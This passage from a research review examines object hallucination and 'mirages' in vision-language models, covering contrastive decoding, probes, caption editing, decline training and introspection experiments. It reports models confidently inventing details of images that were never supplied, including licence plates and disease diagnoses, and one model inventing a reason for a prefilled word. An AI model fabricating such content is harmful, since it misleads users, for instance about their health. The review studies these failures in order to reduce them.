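The evidence for Tan and colleagues' method has a similar gap. The method gives a fine-tuned copy of LLaVA a list of probable objects from a separate object detector, then subtracts the original model's scores from the copy's, using the same formula as contrastive decoding. In one example, LLaVA wrote that someone was cutting a pizza with a knife and fork. The detector gave the knife a probability of 0.18 and the fork 0.09, and the corrected caption mentioned neither. The share of captions with a false object fell from 29.6% to 5.3%, but the comparison does not report how many real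 objects the captions still covered. The method also replaces LLaVA's image-based estimate of which objects are present with the detector's, so the improvement does not show that LLaVA had a usable trace.

Wang and Lai do report the loss of real objects. Their program edits the caption as the model writes it, rather than steering the activations. Each time the model first mentions an object, the program combines the model's own answer about it with the probe's reading to estimate the risk. If the risk is too high, the program deletes the word, bans it and has the model continue from there. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 MSCOCO images, where the original captions mentioned 1,232 real objects.

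| Target share of mentions refused | False mentions | Real objects lost | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 20% | 183 | 50 | 29.2% |
| 30% | 92 | 144 | 16.2% |
| 40% | 35 | 276 | 6.6% |
| 50% | 19 | 412 | 3.6% |

Refusing 20% of mentions removed 248 false ones and 50 real objects, and F1 rose from 82.9 to 84.8. Going from 20% to 30% removed 91 more false mentions but also 94 more real objects, and the last step, from 40% to 50%, removed only 16 more false mentions and 136 more real objects. The trace can therefore reduce hallucination substantially while removing few real objects, but cannot eliminate it without removing many.

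The activations contribute to this result. At 20%, using only the model's answers left 210 false mentions and lost 76 real objects, while using only the probe left 223 and lost 90. Combining the two left fewer false mentions and lost fewer real objects. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar benefit at 20%, where false mentions fell from 440 to 192 and 47 of 1,212 real objects were lost. Many of the remaining 192 were scoring errors, because CHAIR's word list counts the colour orange as a fruit and the "dog" in "no dog" as a dog.

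Banning a word does not remove the model's tendency to write it. When the program banned "bowl" in a description of a kitchen, LLaVA wrote "bowel" instead. Wang and Lai added a table of misspellings and synonyms to catch this, but some hallucinations moved to objects the program did not check. On 500 AMBER images, Qwen3-VL-8B's false mentions of objects outside the official list rose from 153 to 210. Checking a much larger vocabulary reduced total false mentions from 312 to 9, but it also removed 24% of the real objects.

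## What models say when no image is given

When a model is given an image, researchers usually can't tell whether it detected an object or guessed that it was there. They can tell if they remove the image, because every visual detail in the answer must come from the model itself.

Both a pass and a failure on this test can have more than one explanation. A model could pass by detecting that its input contains no image tokens, without evaluating any content. A model that fails may just be going along with the user's assumption that there is a picture, as models did when HalluScope asked about the logo on a cap that was not there.

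### Confident descriptions of missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and birds. They sent the questions to models without any images or further instructions. GPT-5 judged the answers, and any answer that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. On average, more than 60% of the answers from the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were mirages.

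Many of the invented details were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number as BYR 3342 and the size of a crowd as exactly 98 people. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate depended heavily on whether the text implied that an image existed. With a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Responses mentioned the missing image more often in chat interfaces than through the API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message brought the mirages back at similar rates.

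In a medical test, Gemini 3 Pro received the same false claim that an image was attached, with 200 requests for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, outnumbered the two combined. The wording of the requests may have made diseases a more likely answer, since someone who asks for a "final diagnosis" of their own scan probably has a reason to worry. Even so, a user whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of cancer.

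OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar test with CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. With the charts removed, GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer about 34% of the time, whether or not the prompt set strict output rules, such as giving only an integer. GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer 88.8% of the time under strict rules and 54% of the time under lenient ones. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the newer model prioritizing the output rules over abstaining.

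There is less evidence on proprietary models released in 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic tests for "input hallucinations", which include content the model invents for missing inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations the model was worse than GPT-5.2 at seeking context when information might be missing. Neither source gives a mirage rate, and the figures from 2025 may not describe current models.

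### Benchmark scores without images

Models can also answer correctly when no image is given. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

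This ratio overstates how much the models got from the text because it does not subtract the accuracy expected from random guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 75% with the scans and guessed at random without them would keep two-thirds of its accuracy. The multiple-choice instructions also required the models to select an answer, so a model that detected the missing image had no permitted way to say so.

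For three benchmarks, the researchers published how many questions each model answered correctly without images. The table converts these counts to percentages and adds the accuracy with images.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 47.9% → 76.0% | 49.6% → 68.0% | 44.6% → 81.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% → 65.5% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 37.9% → 77.8% |
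| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% → 61.5% | 44.9% → 63.5% | 32.1% → 68.8% |

MMMU-Pro questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its total accuracy but only 45% of its accuracy above chance. Gemini 3 Pro's results on MicroVQA also contradict the claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them. It scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Still, all the scores without images are well above chance, so the text contains a lot of information about the answers.

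Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of each benchmark. Luck would account for many of the removals, since if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions.

The remaining MicroVQA questions are all ones that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the image. With images, its accuracy on them was 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options. This suggests that it often kept the same misleading answer when given the image, although the images may also be unusually hard.

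To find out how much a model can learn from a benchmark's text, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from ReXVQA. On held-out questions, it outperformed the large vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it was trained on questions from the same benchmark, the result is better evidence of patterns in those questions than of how models normally answer.

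### Guessing against assuming an image

Researchers often identify questions that need no image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model. In the first case, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess "based on your knowledge", with a reason.

Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. If the instruction made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

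Asadi and colleagues infer that the model operates in at least two ways. They suggest that when it assumes an image exists, it constructs a plausible picture and gains access to associations that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. If they are right, imagining a picture helps the model retrieve information, much as imagining a couch being turned helps a person judge whether it will fit through a door.

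The change in instructions could be a simpler explanation for the result. Asking for a guess may lead the model to reason less carefully, and "based on your knowledge" may discourage it from comparing the options for clues. The new sentence also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still included an instruction to answer from the provided image.

Another explanation, which doesn't require the model to imagine a picture, is that it memorised some of the questions in training. A prompt in the usual benchmark format may then help it retrieve the answers, while an unusual sentence about a missing image may interfere. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks where the researchers tried it.

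Other results confirm that instructions can have a large effect. Whether GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing charts depended on the output rules, and in a later study, telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its mirage rate. But in OpenAI's test, the output rules did not affect GPT-5.1, the model used in the guessing experiment. These results also concern whether a model answers, not how accurate its answers are.

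A better experiment would vary the two parts of the instruction separately, telling the model that the image is missing without asking for a guess, and asking it to guess while the image is present. If asking for a guess lowered accuracy even with the image, the drop could be explained without a special state in which the model imagines an image. The existing experiment used one model and one combined instruction, so it cannot separate these possibilities, and Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

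### Probes for mirages

A model that can answer without a picture might also ignore a picture it has received. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Since an answer does not reveal whether the model used the image, they had each model answer every question twice, with the image and without it, and labelled the answer with the image by comparing the two:

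- The answer was mirage-like if both responses reached the same conclusion in similar words.
- It was non-mirage if the response without the image expressed uncertainty or said that the model needed the image.
- It was ambiguous if the response without the image was confident but differed from the other in conclusion or wording. The researchers left these cases out.

To compare the wording, they counted how often each word appeared in each response and required the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts to exceed 0.7. "The image shows a fracture" and "the image shows no fracture" have a similarity of 0.8 despite their opposite meanings, so the separate check on the conclusion is essential.

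The labels are still uncertain. A model might guess without an X-ray that a patient has no pneumonia, then examine a healthy X-ray and reach the same conclusion in the same words. The rule would label the second answer mirage-like even though it came from the image, because the rule detects only whether the image changed the answer.

To keep the probes from relying on a question's topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They looked for pairs in which one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another produced a non-mirage answer about the same image. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes trained on these pairs, using the activations passed between layers. Chance accuracy is 50%. The text classifier used only the words of the response.

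| Model and benchmark | Text classifier | Probe on one run | Probe on the difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

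The probes on one run beat the text classifier in every row, though sometimes only narrowly. The researchers fed the whole conversation back into the model before recording its activations, so the probes also had access to the finished answer. A reading of 75% therefore shows a moderate trace of the label after the model has answered, but not that the model could have used it while answering.

The difference probe uses

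Δh = h(image) − h(no image)

where each h is an activation from one of the two runs. Its high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the labels come from comparing the same two runs. When both responses are nearly identical, their activations should be similar too. When the response without the image is a refusal, they should differ much more. The probe could recover much of the labelling rule from the size of this difference alone.

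When a model answers a single question, it has either h(image) or h(no image), depending on whether someone supplied an image, so it cannot subtract one from the other. An outside program could run the model twice, as contrastive decoding does, and apply the probe to the difference. The 97.4% would then measure what that program can detect, while the 75.0% is closer to what is available in the model's own run.

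Ben-Levi and colleagues found no detectable signal in the vision encoder or the projector. This is almost inevitable for the matched pairs, because both members of a pair have the same image and the encoder usually processes the image without the question. It then produces identical vectors for both, which no classifier could separate. The null result gives no reason to think that the encoder works equally well in mirages and in grounded answers.

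The researchers propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model represents a false image internally and answers as if it had seen it. In the other, it uses a shortcut in the text and represents no image. They base this partly on results from VQA-RAD, where the probes were most accurate. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image to answer 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that had produced mirage-like answers, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA.

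Probes trained and tested only on questions that need the image were 58.0% accurate, close to the 60.0% for probes trained and tested on questions that a person could answer from the text. Training on the image questions alone did not help, which suggests that mixing the two kinds did not cause the probes' errors on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA.

Ben-Levi and colleagues then turned to what the model itself could get from the text, with a measure they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

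PHI = log p(a | Q) − log p(a | Q₀)

Here a is the correct answer, Q is the question and Q₀ is the prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. On average, the question made the correct answer more likely on the first two benchmarks and less likely on VQA-RAD, as the proposal predicts. But the first two are multiple-choice tests, and listing the correct answer among the options may alone raise its probability.

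None of this shows that the model represents a false image. The researchers call the division a hypothesis and say that testing it would require steering, ablation or activation patching. For example, removing the representation of a false fracture should change the model's answer if it had formed one, but not if it used a text shortcut.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Models usually learn by minimising the average of −ln p(a), where p(a) is the probability they give the correct answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best possible model that uses it, and the difference is

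L(text only) − L(with image) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer A, given the question Q and, in the second term, the image V. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the image always settles which is right. If both answers are equally likely from the text, using the image reduces the loss by 0.69. If the text already makes one answer 90% likely, using the image reduces it by only 0.33. The more predictable the answers, the less a model gains in training from looking.

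The formula explains why training may only weakly reward the use of images. It does not explain what a model does without an image, because ordinary training includes no such cases, so Ahmed and colleagues added them. They paired each training question with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. For a question about a chest X-ray, the wrong images might be another patient's X-ray and a photograph of a receipt.

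Their method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the projector to bring the representation of a question closer to that of its correct image than to those of four wrong ones. Its loss is

−ln [exp(c₀/τ) / Σ_k exp(c_k/τ)]

where c₀ is the cosine similarity between the question and the correct image, the sum covers all five images, and τ is 0.2. If the correct image has a similarity of 0.5 and the others 0.3, the fraction in brackets is about 0.40, compared with 0.20 if all five were equally similar. The second stage trains small additions to the language model to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise.

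The researchers applied TIDE to 10 open models in 15 training runs and tested each on 1,000 new questions. The models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid images before training and 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. GPT-5.5 judged the answers using captions of the images the models had received. According to human labels, only about 60% of the answers it flagged were mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

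For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, mirages fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on wrong images of a different kind, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. The share of valid images the model refused also rose from 2.6% to 14.8%, and ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across runs. InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, in a run where it refused 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

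The reduction carried over to new material. On MMStar, a benchmark the researchers had not used for training, Qwen's mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. The gains also held when they left an entire subject area out of training and then tested the model on it.

A "blank" image in this study is a black picture, which the language model still receives as image tokens. The experiments therefore do not test the case Asadi and colleagues studied, in which the model receives no image at all.

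### Source monitoring or a check for a match

A model could learn to decline in two ways. It could detect that the detail it is about to give did not come from the image, which would be source monitoring. Or it could check whether the question fits the image, without monitoring where its answer comes from.

Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets of the examples, using only the second stage. The first three columns of results give mirage rates, and the last gives the share of valid images the model refused.

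| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on correct images alone made mirages nearly universal, which supports the view that ordinary training encourages them. When black images were added, the model learned to decline for black images and almost nothing else. It seems to have learned to recognise a black picture rather than to detect when it was inventing a detail, since that ability should also have made it decline more often when a question about an X-ray came with a photograph of a receipt.

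Training on wrong images produced broader results, but a check of whether the image matches the question could explain them, since a black picture doesn't match a question about a tumour. Ahmed and colleagues also tested SigLIP, a separate network that scores how well images and texts match, by using it to reject poorly matched pairs before Qwen could answer. It did about as well as TIDE on this model, reducing mirages to 6.0% while rejecting 25.8% of valid images, compared with 6.0% and 29.2% for one of the TIDE runs. SigLIP has no access to Qwen's answer or activations, so it cannot be monitoring their source. On other models, TIDE more often did better than SigLIP at the same rate of refusals, so it may be detecting something beyond a general match between image and question.

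When the researchers blurred valid images, refusals by the model trained on all four kinds of example rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. This result fits source monitoring better, because the model responded to the loss of visual evidence even though the picture was still the right one. But a matching check would also reject more blurred pictures, because blurring makes it harder to recognise what they show.

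The errors that remain after training are hard to interpret. If a question about one patient's X-ray is paired with another patient's X-ray, a model could read the second X-ray correctly and still give the wrong answer for the first patient. The judge is meant to exclude answers that describe what the wrong image shows, but two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases.

Training models to decline did not improve performance on HallusionBench, a test of whether models depend on what an image shows. Qwen's accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% afterwards, a difference within sampling error. A model that had learned to tell seen details from invented ones might be expected to improve on this test as well.

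A more direct test would use an image that fits the question but lacks the one detail needed to answer it, such as a photograph of the right bottle with the brand name covered. The photograph would pass a matching check, and the model might then invent a brand. With a source monitor, the model could describe the bottle but would decline to name the brand. Hwang and colleagues used a similar design with damaged invoices, and the models they tested often supplied the missing figures.

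## Whether any of these mechanisms is a reality monitor

Researchers can test whether a model distinguishes content it was given from content it generated by controlling the source and then asking the model about it. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) did this with words, adapting a task that psychologists had given to people, in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They tested six open models from the Gemma and Llama families, using only text.

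### Supplied and self-generated words

Each trial used a pair of related words. In half the trials, the model received both words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first and had to generate the second. The model then had to answer whether the second word came from outside or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

All six models identified every one of their own words when the question came within the same short exchange. But the words were still in the models' input, and a model that always answered "mine" would also get a perfect score on its own words. Gemma 3 12B leaned towards answering "mine", recognising only 47.9% of the supplied words when the researchers spread the steps over several turns.

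Some attribution errors began as copying errors. When all the steps came in one turn, Gemma 3 12B replaced 63.2% of the supplied words, and calling a replacement self-generated is not clearly wrong. It correctly labelled all 53 accurately copied words as supplied. When the steps were spread over several turns, it copied much better but labelled only 53.5% of the accurately copied words as supplied, so copying errors do not explain all the attribution errors.

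In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before being asked about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76.3% of the supplied words and 38.5% of their own. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer perceptual detail that, according to Johnson and Raye, memories of external events have. A simpler explanation is that the models tended to answer "supplied", since they gave that answer for 61.5% of their own words too. For most models, d′ was close to 0, meaning they could hardly tell the two sources apart. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, with a d′ of 2.01 in the shorter conversations and 1.62 in the longer ones.

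The models' confidence did not track whether they were right. Without feedback, they were only 0.06 points more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Feedback raised Llama 3.3's d′ in the shorter conversations to 2.28, but the model became more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Gemma 3 12B began to reverse its answers systematically.

A language model in this experiment has an advantage over a person relying on memory, because it can look back at the conversation, where the chat format marks who wrote each word. However, the researchers left the context window at the software's default length, so the model would have lost the earliest words if a conversation outgrew it. The results show how well models track who contributed a word, which is a different ability from distinguishing between objects they saw and objects they guessed.

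### Injected concepts and forced answers

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a form of activation steering called concept injection to place content directly in the activations of nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To inject "bread", for example, he recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the result to the model's activations while it worked on something else.

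In the basic test, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. The experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover it or later Claude models.

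Another test comes closer to reality monitoring. The model read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated word over the same tokens. He asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models succeeded at both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

Injected content therefore need not overwrite what the model has read. But each question specified which source to report, so the model never had to decide whether "bread" came from the sentence or from somewhere else. The model could also have copied the sentence from the layers before the injection, where it remained intact. With very strong injections, models sometimes described the concept as if they perceived it. After an injection of "dust", one answer mentioned "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust".

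Lindsey also tested whether models recognise their own answers. He asked for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, Claude usually called it an accident. When he injected "bread" into the activations for the sentence before the answer, Opus 4.1 more often claimed the word as intentional, and in his examples it invented a reason. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" after the answer, did not have this effect. The model must therefore use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant the word.

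Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. In one example, they asked the model to think of a food but began its answer with "Haggis is", then asked whether someone had prefilled the answer. On the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the vectors that attention reads from the user's request with those from a request that matched the prefill, such as "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth, because the stored intention now matched the answer.

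The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the model makes this comparison only when it has to report. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found an automatic form of recognition. Models with about 70 billion parameters were more certain about the next word when reading their own text than when reading another model's. This effect depends partly on an internal signal for how surprising each incoming word is, but the explicit reports did not use that signal.

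These experiments are the best evidence that a process inside a language model uses a signal about a word's source. However, that signal concerns who wrote the word, not the evidence for it. When a vision-language model writes "fork", the word matches the model's intention whether it came from the image or from a guess, so a check against that intention would accept both.

### Replications and a test with images

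Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the basic injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is.

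They also found that injection can make a model agree to other odd claims. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of answers. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so they still regard part of the effect as genuine. An alarm of this kind is not enough for a reality monitor, which must judge each object separately to reject the fork while keeping the plate.

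With training, models may be able to do more than they do by default. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts they had not trained on, with no false alarms. A model trained this way might still not recognise its ordinary guesses, which involve no artificial vector.

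The most relevant test is in *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), which varied the image and the injected concept independently in six vision-language models. Each model reported what it saw, whether it had received an injected thought and what the thought was. Only Gemma-3-27B reliably identified injected concepts, at a rate of 35% compared with 3% from steering alone, with almost no false alarms.

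The models reported strong injections as things they had seen, much as people with vivid imagery were more likely to judge a faint grating real. They did the same when the injection entered through the visual pathway. When the picture contained a visible object, correct reports of injected thoughts almost disappeared. A model that captions a photograph always has visible objects in its input, so its ability to report injected thoughts correctly is weakest in the setting where it would be needed to detect object hallucinations.

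### Contrastive decoding as a crude monitor

Contrastive decoding uses the contrastive shift to favour words that depend more on the image. This arguably makes it a crude reality monitor, because it estimates where each word comes from and acts on the estimate. Its designers present it as a correction for language priors, and calling it a monitor is an inference from how it works.

The argument is compatible with some of the evidence that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination. Bendre and colleagues tested whether the shift separates false answers from correct ones. A correct guess depends as little on the image as a wrong one, so even a good measure of an answer's source could do badly on this test. Visual contrastive decoding had an AUC close to chance. Instruction contrastive decoding reached 0.639 and self-introspective decoding 0.691, although hallucination still explained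 less than 3% of the variation in their shifts.

A bigger problem is that the model's mention of an object can depend on the image even when the model didn't detect the object there. For example, a fork that the model guessed from a plate can also have a large shift.

Contrastive decoding also never determines a word's source. It adds the shift to the word's score, then discards the shift. Suppose "fork" has a logit of 6.0 and a shift of 0.2, while "plate" has a logit of 3.0 and a shift of 2.0. With an α of 1, their final scores are 6.2 and 5.0, so the model writes "fork". The method doesn't record that "fork" was probably a guess, so the model cannot use that information later, for example to add "I think".

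### Signals that the model does not use

A second possibility is that a signal about source exists but the model doesn't use it. Some researchers have argued for parts of this view. Li and colleagues, who covered objects in photographs with black patches, argued that the output head fails to use information that their probes could detect. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, makes a similar argument about models' own text.

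Cetoli replaced every "the" in the answers of 19 open models with an odd word, such as "scarf", as the models wrote them. All 19 became less certain about the words that followed. Yet fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned that a word had been substituted, and the share that remarked on the odd word at all ranged from 1% to 46% across models. One model's reply explained the word as the model's own joke. The model with the largest rise in uncertainty, gpt-oss-20B, remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies.

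Odd text makes the next word harder to predict whoever wrote it, so this signal may not indicate the text's source. Lederman and Mahowald offer better evidence, from models that seem to have a signal about an internal event but don't report it. When these models denied having received an injected thought, the logit lens often showed a ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers that was 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed it.

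Applying this view to object hallucination requires a further inference, because the unused information in the vision studies is about whether an object is present, not where the word came from. The claim that nothing in the model uses the signal is also too strong. Models rejected about half of the objects they had hallucinated when Wang and Lai asked about them, and Llama compares an answer with its earlier intention when questioned. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that models can use some of these signals when questioned but do not use them reliably while writing.

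### Image tokens marked by position

The architecture also suggests that a vision-language model needs no reality monitor at its input, because a token's position already marks whether it came from the image. A person's imagination reuses the visual system, but the model does not write its own words back into the image tokens, which occupy known positions before the answer.

The mark could disappear when attention brings visual content to the position where the model is about to write a word. Support from the image and the text is added together in that word's score. Suppose a clearly visible fork adds 3 to the score of "fork" and the model's expectations add 1. In another picture, a fork-like shadow adds 1 and expectations add 3. The total is 4 in both cases, so it doesn't show which source contributed more. The written word "fork" is also the same in both captions.

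This argument is an inference, but some findings support it. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' experiments, models reported concepts injected through the visual pathway as seen, as expected if the route into the model marks a concept's source. Rajaram and colleagues could not steer image tokens with directions taken from words, which suggests that image and word representations still differ at that stage.

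Mirages, in which models describe images that nobody supplied, are evidence against the idea that models use position as a mark. If they did, a missing image should be the easiest case to detect, because there are no image tokens at all. The mark exists, but models do not reliably use it. The claim that the mark is later lost may also be too strong. An activation is a long vector rather than a single number, so contributions from the image and the text could point in different directions and remain separable after the model adds them together.

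### Detectors added to the model

According to the last of the four positions, engineers could give a model a working monitor by adding a detector, without making it conscious. Published work supports the claim that an added component can do the monitoring. *Learning a metacognition for object perception* (2020) proposes adding a component that represents how an object recognition system works, so that the combined system can check its own detections. The paper reports tests on synthetic scenes with simulated visual systems of varying quality. Wang and Lai's program does something similar for captions by deleting objects that are probably not in the image.

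The half of the claim about consciousness is an inference from Lau's theory. The theory concerns the status of the perceptual representation, and an added detector can delete "bowl" from a caption without changing how the model represents the picture. Someone who thinks consciousness depends only on function could reply that an added part counts as much as an original one if it does the same job. But both detectors judge whether an object is really there. They would also have to track where the content came from to support even the functional half as a claim about reality monitoring.

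### The mechanisms against the five requirements

The table applies the test derived from reality monitoring theory to the main mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Shared format | Signal varies with source | Process inside the system reads it | Result affects belief or action | Automatic and perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Yes: image and text add to the same word's score | Partly: the shift measures dependence on the image, but an object inferred from the scene also depends on it | No: an outside program compares two runs | Partly: the shift changes the next word, but there is no judgement about source | No: it acts on the final word scores |
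| Attention amplification | Unclear: it acts on image tokens before they influence the word | No: real and invented objects received about equal attention | No: a preset rule raises attention whatever the source | No: the answer changes, but not because of a judgement about source | No: it acts on internal layers but classifies nothing |
| Hidden-state detectors | Unclear: one probe detected a bench in both places, but only in one example | Partly: dependence on the image is one of several cues to whether an object is real | No: a separate probe reads the activations | Only if a program acts on the reading, as Wang and Lai's does | No: it judges an object as the model starts to name it |
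| Steering | Unclear: picture directions changed descriptions, but word directions did not | Unclear: some methods adjust their strength to an internal signal that may not track source | No: researchers choose the direction and a program adds it | No: the output changes without a judgement about source | No: it changes activations but classifies nothing |
| Training to decline | Unclear: the tests compare images, not seen and imagined content | Unclear: a check for a match between image and question could explain the refusals | Possibly: the trained weights are inside the model, but nobody has identified what they respond to | Yes: the model declines to answer | Unclear: the tests record only the written answer |

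No mechanism meets even the first four requirements. Attention amplification and steering fall furthest short because they change how the model processes information without evaluating it. As Wang and Lai point out, these methods do not decide whether to keep or remove individual objects, even when an internal signal controls their strength.

Hidden-state detectors can use a signal related to the image, but they sit outside the model. Training a model to decline changes the model itself, though it doesn't show what signal the model has learned to use. Rivera and Africa's results suggest that training could connect an image-related signal to the model's own behavior, at least when researchers know the source of each training example.

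### Whether an outside detector belongs to the system

Although a linear probe may be described as outside the network, it computes a weighted sum of activations, as a unit in the network does. Its weights could be stored in the same file as LLaVA's without changing LLaVA's output, so where the weights are stored doesn't determine whether the probe is part of the system.

A separate component could also be a reality monitor. Dijkstra and colleagues propose that higher-level circuits in the brain evaluate signals from sensory areas. By contrast, a model of metacognition in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (2021) computes its main monitoring signals at every level of the hierarchy, and no single component does all the monitoring.

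A better criterion is whether the rest of the model can use the result. LLaVA's switch from "bowl" to "bowel" suggests that Wang and Lai's program had blocked a word without changing what the model was describing. If a user then asked LLaVA whether it had seen a bowl, the probe's reading would not affect its answer unless the program intervened again. Only LLaVA and the program together act on the reading. By contrast, Llama's check for prefilled text directly affects what it reports.

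A company that wants fewer false objects in captions may care only about how the combined system performs. The boundary between the model and outside programs matters more for claims about what the model itself represents, because an outside program can remove a false object from a caption while the model still represents that object as part of the scene.

### Whether truth labels can train a source monitor

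Most detectors are trained or evaluated on labels for whether an object is present. Suppose a model mentions 1,000 objects, and researchers somehow know the source of each mention and whether it is true.

| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| From the image | 700 | 50 |
| Guessed from the prior | 150 | 100 |

A perfect truth detector would flag the 150 absent objects, and a perfect source monitor would flag the 250 guesses. The truth detector would miss 150 of the guesses because they happened to be right, and it would flag 50 objects that the model had misperceived. The two would still agree on 800 of the 1,000 mentions, so high agreement is not good evidence that a truth detector tracks the source of each mention.

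A detector trained on truth labels will use a signal about source only to the extent that it helps predict truth. If guesses about kitchens are usually right, the detector may learn to accept them. Accepting them makes it better at correcting captions but worse at monitoring source.

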